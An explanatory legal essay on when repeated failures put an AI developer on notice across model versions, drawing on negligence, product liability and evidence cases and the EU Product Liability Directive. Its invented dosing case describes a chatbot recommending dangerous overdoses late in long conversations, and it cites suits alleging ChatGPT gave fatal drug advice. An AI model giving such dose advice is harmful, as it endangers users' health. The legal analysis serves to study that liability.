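# When repeated failures put an AI developer on notice across model versions

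## What it means for a developer to be on notice of a failure

A court treats a party as being on notice of a danger if the party knew or should have known about it. This is easy to apply to a product that stays the same. A carmaker that has received many letters about failing brakes, for example, is on notice about those brakes. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and successive versions can fail in the same way. No US court has yet given final judgment on whether failures in one version of a language model put its developer on notice about the next. Anyone judging this now must reason from ordinary negligence and product liability law, and from some facts about how developers build these models.

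In an invented example, the dosing case, a company releases version 1 of a general-purpose chatbot. In short conversations it answers questions about medicines well, giving the dose on the label and suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist, but in long ones it sometimes gets them wrong. A woman who has been chatting for two hours about her back pain asks whether she can take more of her painkiller, and the chatbot recommends an amount well over the safe daily limit. She checks the packet, takes nothing and complains. Two more users send similar complaints that month. The developer reproduces the problem, trains the model on some examples of careful answers, adds a line about medicines to its standing instructions and closes the ticket. Nobody complains about version 2. Version 3 comes out eight months after the first complaint. A few weeks later, a man who has been talking to it for half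 the night about his insomnia asks about his sleeping tablets, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. He takes it, ends up in hospital with a lasting injury, and sues.

Real complaints are much like this. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* lists claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The man in the dosing case survived, so he would bring all of these except wrongful death.

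### Negligence

A negligence claim has four parts, usually called duty, breach, causation and harm. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed him reasonable care and failed to provide it, and that this failure caused him a real injury. Courts divide causation into factual causation, which is whether the injury would have happened anyway, and proximate causation, which is whether the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness for liability to be fair.

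Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of how negligence law should treat autonomous AI agents, finds that US courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable party in the defendant's place would have anticipated that general kind of harm.

The judge decides whether a developer owed a duty of care. Most states treat foreseeability as a factor in that decision, but Arizona and Wisconsin leave it for the jury to consider at a later stage. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would probably struggle to argue that it owes its users no duty of care. The argument is stronger when a user hurts someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI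 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The version 1 complaints matter most to the question of breach. The jury weighs how likely an injury was, how bad it could be and what precautions were available, from the standpoint of a reasonable person with the knowledge that the defendant had, or should have had, at the time. Before the complaints, the developer could say that nobody had seen the chatbot do this. By the release of version 3 it could not, and an obvious and fairly easy precaution was to run some long conversations about medicines and read the answers. The exact injury need not be foreseeable for breach. Abungu borrows an illustration from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

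Proximate cause is a stricter test, because the jury looks at the specific injury to the specific plaintiff. Abungu quotes a Connecticut test that requires the harm to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The result then depends largely on how each side describes the risk. The developer will describe it narrowly, citing the sleeping tablets, the new model and wording that no tester had seen, while the plaintiff will say that the chatbot recommended an overdose late in a long conversation, as it had before. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks that how generally the risk is described will decide many AI cases. She argues for a general description when a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, since companies know the technology has this problem and sell it anyway. Abungu reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that developers chose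 to build systems that are hard to interpret and predict, so they should not benefit when those systems behave unexpectedly.

Both proposals come from academics, and a court could reject them. The man in the dosing case depends on them less than most plaintiffs would, because he can cite three complaints about nearly the same thing. He does not have to argue that AI is unpredictable in general and that the developer should have expected something to go wrong.

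### Defective design and failure to warn

Product liability offers him two more claims if a chatbot is a product, which is still contested. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app. The court treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect came from the app's design, according to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), a note on the ruling by the law firm Winston & Strawn. But in a May 2026 motion, Google argued that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product claims, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

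California's test for defective design comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978), a case about a construction loader whose load of lumber fell on its operator. The state's Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. A design is also defective if the plaintiff shows that it caused the injury and the manufacturer fails to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing benefits against risks, the jury can consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

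Neither route requires the plaintiff to prove that the manufacturer knew anything. The jury judges the product with hindsight, and the liability is strict in the sense that a company can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution. For the consumer-expectation route, California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) quotes a ruling that evidence of what scientists knew about a danger, and when, is irrelevant because only the consumer's expectations count.

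On the design claim, the man could in theory ignore version 1, but he probably wouldn't. Courts keep the consumer-expectation test for products about which everyday experience gives people some minimum expectation of safety. The developer would say that nobody has settled expectations about the third hour of a conversation with a chatbot, and the man would answer that everyone expects not to be talked into an overdose. If the judge requires the risk-benefit test instead, the old complaints bear on how likely the danger was, and the old patch, if it worked for a while, bears on whether a safer design was feasible. The line between negligence and strict liability is also less clear than *Barker* suggests. The same instruction quotes a 1998 California appeal decision, *Lambert v. General Motors*, under which the two "merge" when the case depends on a design defect.

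Failure-to-warn claims again require knowledge, even in the version that lawyers call strict. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company distributed the product. The law holds the company to the knowledge of an expert who keeps up with the field, so not having read the research is no defense. For the negligent version, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) requires that the company "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger. It also requires that a reasonable company would have given a warning, which the strict version does not.

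The date in the strict version matters for a company that keeps releasing models. If version 3 is the product, the relevant knowledge is whatever existed when version 3 was released, and by then the complaints had been in the developer's files for months. The developer will point to the line on the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. The jury usually decides whether a warning was adequate, and a general caution about mistakes does not obviously warn users that advice on doses gets worse as a conversation goes on. The man must also persuade the jury that the missing warning was a substantial factor in his injury, which may be hard if he would have taken the tablets anyway.

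### Punitive damages

Punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff, require proof of much more knowledge than ordinary damages do. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Short of an intent to injure, malice means despicable conduct by someone who was aware of its probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them, so it isn't enough that they should have known. The person with this awareness must be an officer, a director or a "managing agent" (an employee whose decisions ultimately determine company policy) who did the act, authorized it or approved it afterwards.

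On the facts so far, the man's claim for punitive damages would likely fail. Support staff read the complaints and engineers tried to fix the problem, and a sincere attempt at a fix is poor evidence of deliberate disregard. His claim would be stronger if an executive with authority over releases had seen a test in which version 3 still gave dangerous doses in long conversations, and had released it anyway. In setting the amount, a jury may also consider whether the conduct was part of a pattern. It may treat harm to other people as a sign of how blameworthy the conduct was, but it may not punish the company directly for those injuries.

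### Actual notice, constructive notice and proof of a defect

The online magazine AMU Edge uses the example of an escaped tiger to explain the two kinds of notice. A zookeeper has actual notice if he sees the tiger out of its cage or hears about it from a visitor. He has constructive notice if he didn't know but would have known had he been doing his job.

The three complaints gave the developer actual notice of what version 1 did, but not of what version 3 did, because version 3 did not exist yet. The plaintiff therefore has to argue either that the developer knew of a general danger that any successor might share, or that it should have found out whether version 3 shared the danger.

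California's jury instructions on dangerous premises support the second argument, though only by analogy. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2024), an owner should have known of a hazard if it existed long enough for reasonable care to uncover it in time to repair it or warn people. If a shop made no inspection within a reasonable time before the accident, the jury may infer that the hazard was there long enough to find. But a shop that inspected reasonably is not in breach merely because a customer slipped. A developer that never tests long conversations is somewhat like a shop that never inspects its floors.

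Under a second premises rule, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1012. Knowledge of Employee Imputed to Owner* (2025), the jury must conclude that an owner knew of a hazard if the owner's employee created it in the course of work. A developer's employees create everything about a model, so if this rule applied to AI developers, they would have notice of every failure on the day of release. The "knew or reasonably should have known" test for products would then be redundant, which is a good reason to doubt that a court would extend the rule to AI developers.

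Notice of a danger is also separate from proof of a defect. If the first woman had misread the packet and the chatbot's answer was fine, her complaint would not prove a defect, but it would still have given the developer a reason to investigate. A plaintiff can also prove under *Barker* that a design is defective even if nobody had notice. The version 1 complaints help show what the developer knew, but they do not establish that version 3 is defective or that its advice caused the man's injury.

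### What counts as a new version

A developer builds a chatbot in stages, and a failure can enter or survive at each one. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the developer adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text, including bad medical advice.

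Next the developer fine-tunes the network on example conversations in which a person or another model has written the sort of reply the developer wants. The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies, and human raters, a second model that imitates raters, or an automatic check gives each one a score, called a reward signal. Training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. If raters favour confident and accommodating answers, the model can become more confident and accommodating on every subject, including sleeping tablets.

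Two further layers do not change the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Safeguards are separate filters that check the model's inputs or outputs and can block them.

A model version is a released or internally used model that differs from another in weights, training, system prompt or safeguards. Editing one sentence of the system prompt creates a new version, as does training a model from scratch, and you can't tell from the product name which of these happened. The patch in the dosing case created a new version, although the company kept calling it version 1. A version's lineage is what it takes from earlier versions. Version 3 might come from a new pretraining run and still reuse the old fine-tuning examples or reward signal, or be trained on version 2's replies.

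### Why a patch may not end the failure

Suppose a pharmacy's dose calculator confuses milligrams with micrograms, and makes the same mistake every time with the same numbers. An engineer finds the faulty line and corrects it. If the calculation then comes out right, the engineer can be fairly confident that the mistake is gone.

A chatbot's dangerous advice usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code, because it comes from all the model's weights acting together. Developers also normally build some randomness into the replies, so the same question can get a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth. Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a network, but developers ordinarily deal with a bad tendency by training against it and measuring how often it still appears. Suppose this training cuts the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 50 long conversations about medicines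 to 1 in 2,000. A tester who tries 100 such conversations then has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if users have 200,000 of them a month, about 100 will still include a dangerous answer.

Both sides can use the fact that a patch of this kind lowers the rate of a failure without eliminating it. The developer can argue that reasonable care does not require a rate of zero, which no one knows how to reach. The plaintiff can argue that a developer who understands its own technology knows the failure can recur after a patch, so closing the ticket was no reason to stop checking for it.

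It also means that developers should track failure classes across versions rather than list individual bugs. Each complaint describes an incident, which is one event in which the model's behaviour caused harm or could have. A failure class is a group of incidents that share a behaviour, the conditions that trigger it and a likely harm, whatever the wording or version involved. In the dosing case, the class might be "recommends unsafe doses, late in long conversations, with a risk of overdose". Lawyers will define the class more broadly or more narrowly.

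Judging version 3 requires answers to three questions. The first is whether the harm was foreseeable given the trouble with version 1. That depends partly on how alike the incidents are, which US courts examine through a test of substantial similarity. The second is whether the developer tracked the failure from one version to the next or stopped tracking it when the ticket closed. The third is whether version 3 inherited the failure. If version 3 shows the same failure class as version 1, the failure has persisted, whatever the reason. It is inherited only if something carried over through the lineage caused it. If the same failure arises again from a separate cause, it is an independent recurrence. The developer could be liable either way, since a harm can be foreseeable even if the failure wasn't inherited, but inheritance would tie the man's injury to something the developer already had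 when the first complaint came in.

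## How courts use earlier incidents to prove foreseeability

The man injured by version 3 wants the jury to hear about the three complaints against version 1. The developer wants to keep them out, because jurors who learn that the chatbot had recommended overdoses before may decide against the developer on that basis alone. The judge decides whether to admit the complaints, usually before trial, based on how closely the old incidents resemble the new one and what the plaintiff wants to use them to prove.

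### How an earlier incident reaches the jury

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A complaint about an overdose meets this standard. But judges worry that evidence of other people's accidents will inflame a jury or turn one trial into several small trials about each accident, so they impose extra conditions.

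The usual test comes up in *Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment Group, LLC* (2020), as published by Justia. The manager of a supermarket's meat department left a meat saw running, walked away, then came back and reached over it. The saw's guard protected people only if the operator moved it into place by hand, and he lost an arm to the unguarded blade. His lawyers showed the jury summaries from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, of eight other saw injuries. The jury awarded him and his wife $4,050,000, and the manufacturer appealed.

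The Eleventh Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, applied a three-part test. The earlier incidents must be substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit, must not be too remote in time, and must have value as evidence that outweighs any potential prejudice or confusion. As worded, the last condition is stricter for plaintiffs than Rule 403, the general federal rule, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence only if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

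The manufacturer argued that the eight accidents were too different from the one in the case. One worker had switched the saw off but left the guard up, and another's wet hand had slipped while he was lowering it. None had walked away and come back. The court thought these differences hardly mattered, because every accident involved a guard that someone had to move by hand and a person who wasn't paying enough attention, the combination the plaintiff's experts had called dangerous. Six of the eight accidents had happened by 2010, when the saw was made. The court also repeated that evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts the other side.

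Appeal courts overturn rulings like this only when trial judges have abused their broad discretion. *Crawford* therefore establishes that a judge may admit evidence of accidents with this degree of similarity. A stricter judge might have excluded a few of them and also been upheld on appeal.

The party that offers the incidents must show that all three conditions are met, as Judge Beth Bloom wrote in the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance software. This is hard for plaintiffs because the facts they need are mostly in the defendant's files. They get those facts through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, and they do not have to prove similarity at that stage.

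*In re Cooper Tire & Rubber Co.* (Holmes, 2009) concerned which tires a manufacturer had to produce records on in discovery. The tread of a Cooper tire separated on a Utah highway, and the van rolled over, killing nine of the eleven people inside. Cooper offered documents only on tires built to the same internal specification within a year of the one that failed. The survivors and families wanted records on other models that shared the components they blamed, and complained that Cooper was treating "substantially similar" as "identical". Two judges in Utah sided with them, and the Tenth Circuit declined to intervene. Judge Holmes wrote that one party should not be able to limit discovery to its own theory of the case.

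The ruling is weaker than it looks because the court did not have to decide whether the other tires were similar. Cooper had asked for an extraordinary order, which requires a clear and indisputable right. The court also warned that a broad theory does not by itself justify broad discovery, and naming five specific flaws in the tire helped the families. In the dosing case, a developer that regards each version as a separate product would offer only version 3's records. The man would do better to request the records of every version that shared version 3's fine-tuning examples or reward signal than everything about the company's chatbots.

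### Why the required similarity depends on the purpose

As Holmes explained, a court requires a high degree of similarity when a plaintiff offers other incidents to show that a highly dangerous condition existed. The court relaxes this requirement when the plaintiff offers them to show that the maker had notice of a potential defect.

The jury has to infer different things depending on whether earlier incidents are offered to prove a defect or to prove notice. Suppose a plaintiff cites ten crashes to show that a car's brakes are defective. If four of the drivers were drunk and three were on ice, the crashes are poor evidence about the brakes. But if all ten drivers had written to the carmaker saying that their brakes had failed, the carmaker would have had good reason to inspect the brakes, even though some of the letters turned out to be wrong.

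In *Dorothy Jackson v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Company* (Goldberg, 1986), the trial judge had required earlier accidents to be nearly identical to the one at issue. Oscar Jackson was changing a truck tire on a multi-piece wheel in Dallas in 1979. He had fitted a Goodyear ring to a Firestone base. While his supervisor was hammering a balancing weight onto the rim, the wheel exploded and the ring apparently hit Jackson in the forehead, leaving him with severe brain damage. The judge let the jury hear only about accidents involving that exact combination of ring and base. The plaintiff's expert knew of no others, so the manufacturers could call the accident unique, and they won at trial.

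The Fifth Circuit reversed in part. Goldberg wrote that what counts as similar depends on the alleged defect. If the complaint had been only that these two parts fit badly together, the trial judge would have been right. But Jackson's widow argued that all multi-piece wheels are dangerous because the risk of a poor fit is too great and users are unlikely to notice it. Accidents with other multi-piece wheels could help show how great that danger was. Any explosion of a multi-piece wheel that had failed to seat properly was also similar enough to help show what the manufacturers knew, and the differences affected only how much weight the jury gave it. Firestone's manager of technical services had testified that he spent at least three-quarters of his time examining multi-piece wheels involved in explosions, but the trial judge had not let the widow's lawyer ask him about them.

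A developer who says that version 3 had never recommended an overdose before repeats the manufacturers' argument about the ring and the base. The man can answer as the widow did, by alleging a broader defect, that this company's chatbots give unsafe doses late in long conversations. To win on that claim, he also has to prove the broader defect.

*Hessen v. Jaguar Cars, Inc.* (Fay, 1990) is even closer to a dispute about versions. In 1984, a 1980 Jaguar caught fire in a Florida garage and badly damaged the house. Jaguar had recalled cars of the same model because their fuel hose connections could deteriorate and leak, but the first recalled car was built a month after this one. The homeowners' insurer, Allstate, sued Jaguar. The trial judge barred any mention of the recall until Allstate produced evidence that this car had the same defect. After Allstate's expert testified that it did, the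 jury heard about the recall and about complaints of fuel leaks and odors from owners of cars built before the recalled ones. Jaguar had also been fitting the new hoses to those older cars. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the trial judge's rulings. Jaguar's choice of where to begin the recall did not settle whether cars built before and after that point shared a defect.

The litigation over General Motors' ignition switches was easier because the crashes had a part in common, an advantage few people suing over a chatbot will have. GM began recalling 2.6 million vehicles in 2014 over a switch that could stall the engine and stop the airbags from deploying, although it had been aware of a possible problem a decade earlier, according to Carrier Management (2016). For the first trial, the plaintiff offered evidence of 15 other crashes. All involved the same switch and a substantial frontal impact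 in which the airbags failed to deploy. Judge Jesse Furman found a case for admitting at least some of them but said he would vet them seriously before trial, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *'Similar Incident' Evidence Permitted at GM Trial* (2016).

The relaxed standard still has limits. In *Sorrels v. NCL* (2015), a passenger who had slipped on a cruise ship's wet pool deck offered evidence of 22 other falls on the ship's teak floors over four years to help show that the cruise line knew of the danger. The Eleventh Circuit ruled that the trial judge could exclude all of them. None had happened where she fell, and only three of the passengers had reported slipping on rainwater, one of them in high heels and another in worn sandals. She could still argue notice, however, because there was also testimony that the crew sometimes put up warning signs on the deck after rain.

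A company's own precautions can therefore be better evidence of notice than a long list of accidents, if the precautions address the same danger. The developer in the dosing case did something similar to putting up the sign when it added a line about medicines to its standing instructions. Federal Rule 407 stops plaintiffs from using a fix to prove negligence or a defect only if the fix was made after the injury in the lawsuit, so it would not exclude the patch to version 1, which the developer made months before the man was hurt.

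Under these cases, the court would probably admit the man's three complaints as evidence of notice. They describe the same behaviour in the same kind of conversation, and the first came in less than a year before his injury. It would be harder to use them to prove that version 3 was dangerous, because the developer would point out that it had since changed the weights, the training and the instructions. The man would need an expert to connect the two versions, as Allstate did with the two groups of cars. The judge could also admit the complaints only as evidence of notice and tell the jurors not to treat them as proof of a defect, though jurors may struggle to follow that instruction.

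### Whether there has to be an earlier incident at all

Courts have had to decide whether a harm can be foreseeable when nothing like it has happened before. Much of the argument comes from cases in which crime victims sued the owner of the property where they were attacked.

In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), the trial judge ended a case over the shooting of a doctor in a hospital parking lot, partly because there was no evidence of similar attacks there. The California Supreme Court reversed and held that foreseeability depends on all the circumstances, including the nature and location of the property. It objected that if a prior similar incident were required, the first victim would always lose, however obvious the danger, and owners would have less reason to take precautions until someone got hurt. It also objected that judges had no consistent way to decide how similar,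 recent or nearby the earlier incident had to be.

Eight years later the same court partly retreated. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a man had raped a woman at the shop where she worked, and she argued that the landlord should have hired security guards. The court weighed the likelihood of an attack against the cost of preventing it. Guards are expensive, so it required a high degree of foreseeability, which it thought plaintiffs could "rarely, if ever" prove without earlier violent crimes on the premises. It accepted that a lower degree might be enough where simple measures would prevent the harm. The court worried that, because violent crime can happen almost anywhere, every landlord would need guards if the general possibility of crime were enough.

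Georgia's Supreme Court took the broader view in *CVS v. Carmichael* (2023), in which a man sued after a robber shot him in a pharmacy's parking lot. The court held that a jury should consider the totality of the circumstances and that earlier similar crimes are relevant but not essential. In 2025 the legislature narrowed this rule with a negligent security statute that generally requires a specific warning, earlier similar conduct on or near the property, or knowledge that the attacker was dangerous.

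Earlier incidents may not prove foreseeability if they are too general. In *J.F. v. Carnival Corporation* (Newsom, 2025), a teenager sued after three other passengers sexually assaulted her in a cabin. She cited 102 reports of sexual misconduct between passengers on Carnival's ships over three years, at least 54 of them in cabins. The Eleventh Circuit held that these figures did not put Carnival on notice of the risk to her, because they had too little connection with the events of that night. Newsom added that the result might be different if the reported assaults had resembled hers more closely, or if the data had shown that passengers faced a materially higher risk than people on land. A plaintiff who sued a chatbot developer with only a count of complaints about bad medical answers could expect a similar response.

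The case for requiring an earlier incident seems weaker for an AI developer than for a landlord. A landlord has to pay guards every year to stop criminals it doesn't control, while a developer built the product that did the harm, and running long test conversations costs far less than a security force. Ordinary product liability law also has no general rule that the first victim must lose. But a chatbot can go wrong in so many ways that almost any bad answer will look predictable afterwards, and requiring an earlier complaint or failed test gives some protection against hindsight. The man in the dosing case can satisfy either test, but the choice between them would have mattered more to the first woman if she had taken the tablets.

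### What earlier incidents leave unproved

Allstate needed more than a recall letter to win its case, because Florida law required it to prove that the defect more likely than not caused the fire. Its expert testified that the way the hose connected to the fuel injectors made it prone to deteriorate, and that the fire came from a leak at the hose or the connection on one particular injector. Jaguar argued that the expert could not say exactly why the fuel had leaked, but Fay held that his testimony was enough for the jury to find that there was a defect and that it caused the fire.

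The man likewise needs evidence beyond the old complaints: the transcript of his conversation with version 3, expert testimony on that version's design, and his own testimony about why he took the tablets.

Knowing about a danger also doesn't make a company careless, since it may have responded sensibly. The developer will point to its patch and to the lack of complaints about version 2, but the lack of complaints may not mean the patch worked. The first woman noticed the mistake only because she checked the packet, and someone who took a slightly excessive dose and felt sick the next day might never have connected the two. For this reason, many courts require a defendant relying on a clean record to show that enough people used the product under similar conditions and that the defendant would have heard about any accidents.

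### Hearsay and incidents after the harm

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The first woman's email is hearsay if the man offers it to prove that version 1 recommended an overdose. It is not hearsay if he offers it to prove that the developer had received such a complaint before releasing version 3, because the complaint would have alerted the developer whether or not it was accurate. A court may therefore admit the email as evidence of notice but not as evidence of a defect.

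A company's own documents are easier to use against it. In the wheel case, Goldberg thought most of the manufacturers' internal records should be admissible against the company whose employees wrote them as part of their jobs. Most would be hearsay against the other manufacturer. Even if the rules excluded a document's contents, its presence in the files would tend to prove knowledge. An engineer's note that read "reproduced the overdose, retraining" would be strong evidence against the developer.

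Government reports have their own exception to the hearsay rule, which covers factual findings from a legally authorized investigation. The opponent must show that the report is untrustworthy, for instance because the investigation started late or the investigator was unskilled or biased. When the saw manufacturer suggested that OSHA's anonymous investigators might have been inexperienced, the Eleventh Circuit refused to assume so. But if a report repeats what a witness said, that statement needs its own exception. One of the OSHA summaries repeated the account of a manager who had not seen the accident. An entry that a volunteer compiled from news stories for an online list of AI incidents would not fit the exception for government reports.

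Incidents that happen after the harm can't show what the maker knew beforehand, but a document written later can if it describes what the maker already knew. The trial judge in the wheel case excluded documents dated after Firestone made the parts. One was an April 1966 report by Firestone's chief engineer of truck tire design, who drew on many years of experience to argue that tubeless tires on single-piece wheels were much safer. Firestone had made the part that January. Goldberg called the cutoff "essentially arbitrary" because the report described things that the company must already have known. By the same reasoning, a review written after the man's injury could be used against the developer if it said that staff had been seeing the problem since version 1.

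Later incidents may also help prove that the product was dangerous. Under Texas strict liability law at the time, a plaintiff could prove this using what anyone had learned by the trial.

A developer can change or withdraw a hosted chatbot on any day, while a manufacturer loses that control over a wheel once it leaves the factory. The man could therefore argue that complaints about version 3 that came in after the release still count as notice if they came before his own conversation. That argument is stronger in states that recognize a duty to warn after sale.

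### Knowledge a maker should have had

The saw manufacturer's witness, a longtime employee, testified that he had not known about the earlier injuries on the company's saws, or that OSHA published reports of such injuries on its website. The reports were not excluded on that account. The Eleventh Circuit held that they were relevant to whether the company had notice, and observed that six of the eight named the company's own Hobart brand. It left the question of whether the company was on notice to the jury, which could easily conclude that a saw company should read public reports of finger amputations involving its saws.

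Under negligence law, a maker is responsible for the knowledge it "could, or should, have had" when it acted, in Goldberg's words. He cited *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case in which the same court held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge and also required them to test and inspect their own products. The duty to test matters more for AI developers, since published research will seldom cover the exact model a company is about to release. A developer can't defend itself by saying it ran no long conversations if a few dozen would have exposed the dosing problem. It has a much better argument that reasonable testing would have missed the failure if it appeared once in 2,000 conversations.

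Incidents at other companies can also help prove foreseeability. The order in the wheel case had barred any mention of documents written by companies outside the lawsuit. Goldberg wrote that the widow should be allowed to show, if she could, that products similar in all relevant respects had a long record of accidents and that the manufacturers were well aware of it. In the saw case, the plaintiff's expert testified that the industry had known of the danger since 1917.

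Public incidents involving a rival's chatbot are probably relevant to what an AI developer should have foreseen, if the two systems are alike in whatever produced the failure. Developers train large chatbots in broadly similar ways. If researchers had published a finding that a competitor's model became less reliable about doses in long conversations, a reasonable developer would have checked its own model for the same problem. A complaint in the competitor's private support queue is different, because even a careful developer could not have found it. Lawsuits, news reports and posts by angry users fall between these two cases, and no court has said how many of them a developer has to read.

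### The European Union's approach to updates

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes some of this argument unnecessary. Each member state must pass laws applying it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

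Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer sued in Europe could not defend itself by arguing that its chatbot became dangerous only when the company switched users to version 3.

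Earlier incidents would still matter to one defense, unless national law excludes it. Under this defense, a manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect. A developer could hardly argue this about a failure that three users had reported eight months earlier, unless it could show that version 3 had a different defect.

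## How one court compared accidents across software versions

*Benavides v. Tesla*, decided by a federal trial court in Florida, is the closest existing ruling on notice across software versions. The plaintiffs blamed a fatal crash on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and wanted the jury to hear about more than 200 other Autopilot crashes. Tesla had sold several models and kept changing the system's hardware and software, so Judge Beth Bloom had to decide whether those changes mattered. She ruled on the question the day before the trial began, and a week later she changed her answer for most of the crashes.

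### The crash and the alleged defects

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, thinking Autopilot would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was driving with Autopilot on, on a rural two-lane road a few miles from home. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on roads like this, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

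The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The parties disputed whether McGee, the driver, had disabled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. In three months of ownership, he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot when a driver keeps ignoring its warnings. He often regained the use of Autopilot by pulling over, putting the car in park and driving off again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

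At trial, the plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla. One was geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers turn it on elsewhere. The other two were a camera to check that the driver was watching the road and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers.

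### The eight facts

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude evidence of all other crashes from the trial. She could not tell from the first round of filings whether any were similar enough to McGee's, so she told the plaintiffs to supply eight pieces of information about each one, according to the Southern District of Florida's order of 13 July 2025. These were the car's year and model, the date, any differences between its Autopilot and McGee's, whether Autopilot was on, the type of collision, the alleged defect, a way to prove the crash without hearsay, and anything else that would help her compare it with McGee's.

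Bloom asked the plaintiffs to identify the differences between the versions of Autopilot, which suggests that a different version did not by itself disqualify a crash.

### The order of 13 July 2025

The plaintiffs described only three crashes in detail. Josh Brown crashed a 2015 Model S in 2016 after relying on Autopilot for a long stretch. In Kanagawa, Japan, a 2016 Model X was following a slower vehicle. When that vehicle moved over to pass an obstruction, the Tesla sped up to its set speed without detecting the stationary vehicle, motorcycle and pedestrians ahead. A few months before McGee's crash, a driver named Banner turned on Autopilot in a 2018 Model 3 and took his hands off the wheel. About ten seconds later, the car drove under a truck trailer crossing the highway, and the impact sheared off the car's roof.

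Tesla replied that none of these drivers had been pressing the accelerator, holding the wheel or reaching for something they had dropped, and that none had hit a vehicle parked sideways at the edge of the road. It also listed differences in model year, Autopilot hardware, software and firmware.

Bloom admitted evidence of all three crashes. One driver had been watching a movie, one had been asleep, and nobody had established what distracted the third. She thought the crashes tended to show that Tesla knew its monitoring did not keep drivers attentive, and it mattered little that McGee was distracted by a phone instead. Tesla had a stronger argument about the accelerator, which might explain why McGee's car didn't brake. But the plaintiffs alleged several defects, and the accelerator was irrelevant to whether Autopilot made drivers complacent. A crash could therefore be similar enough to serve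 as evidence of one alleged defect but not another.

In a footnote, the judge wrote that Tesla had listed the hardware and software differences but had not explained why they "materially distinguish" the other crashes, given what the plaintiffs were using those crashes to prove. A change of version could still matter under her ruling. She might have excluded the Brown crash if Tesla had shown that McGee's car monitored its driver very differently from Brown's.

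The plaintiffs had the burden of showing similarity, but Bloom also quoted a rule in some tension with this, that a party trying to exclude evidence before trial must show that it is inadmissible on every ground. In practice, the plaintiffs had to show that the crashes had something important in common, and Tesla then had to explain why its own changes made a difference. That division seems fair, since Tesla knew what it had changed and why.

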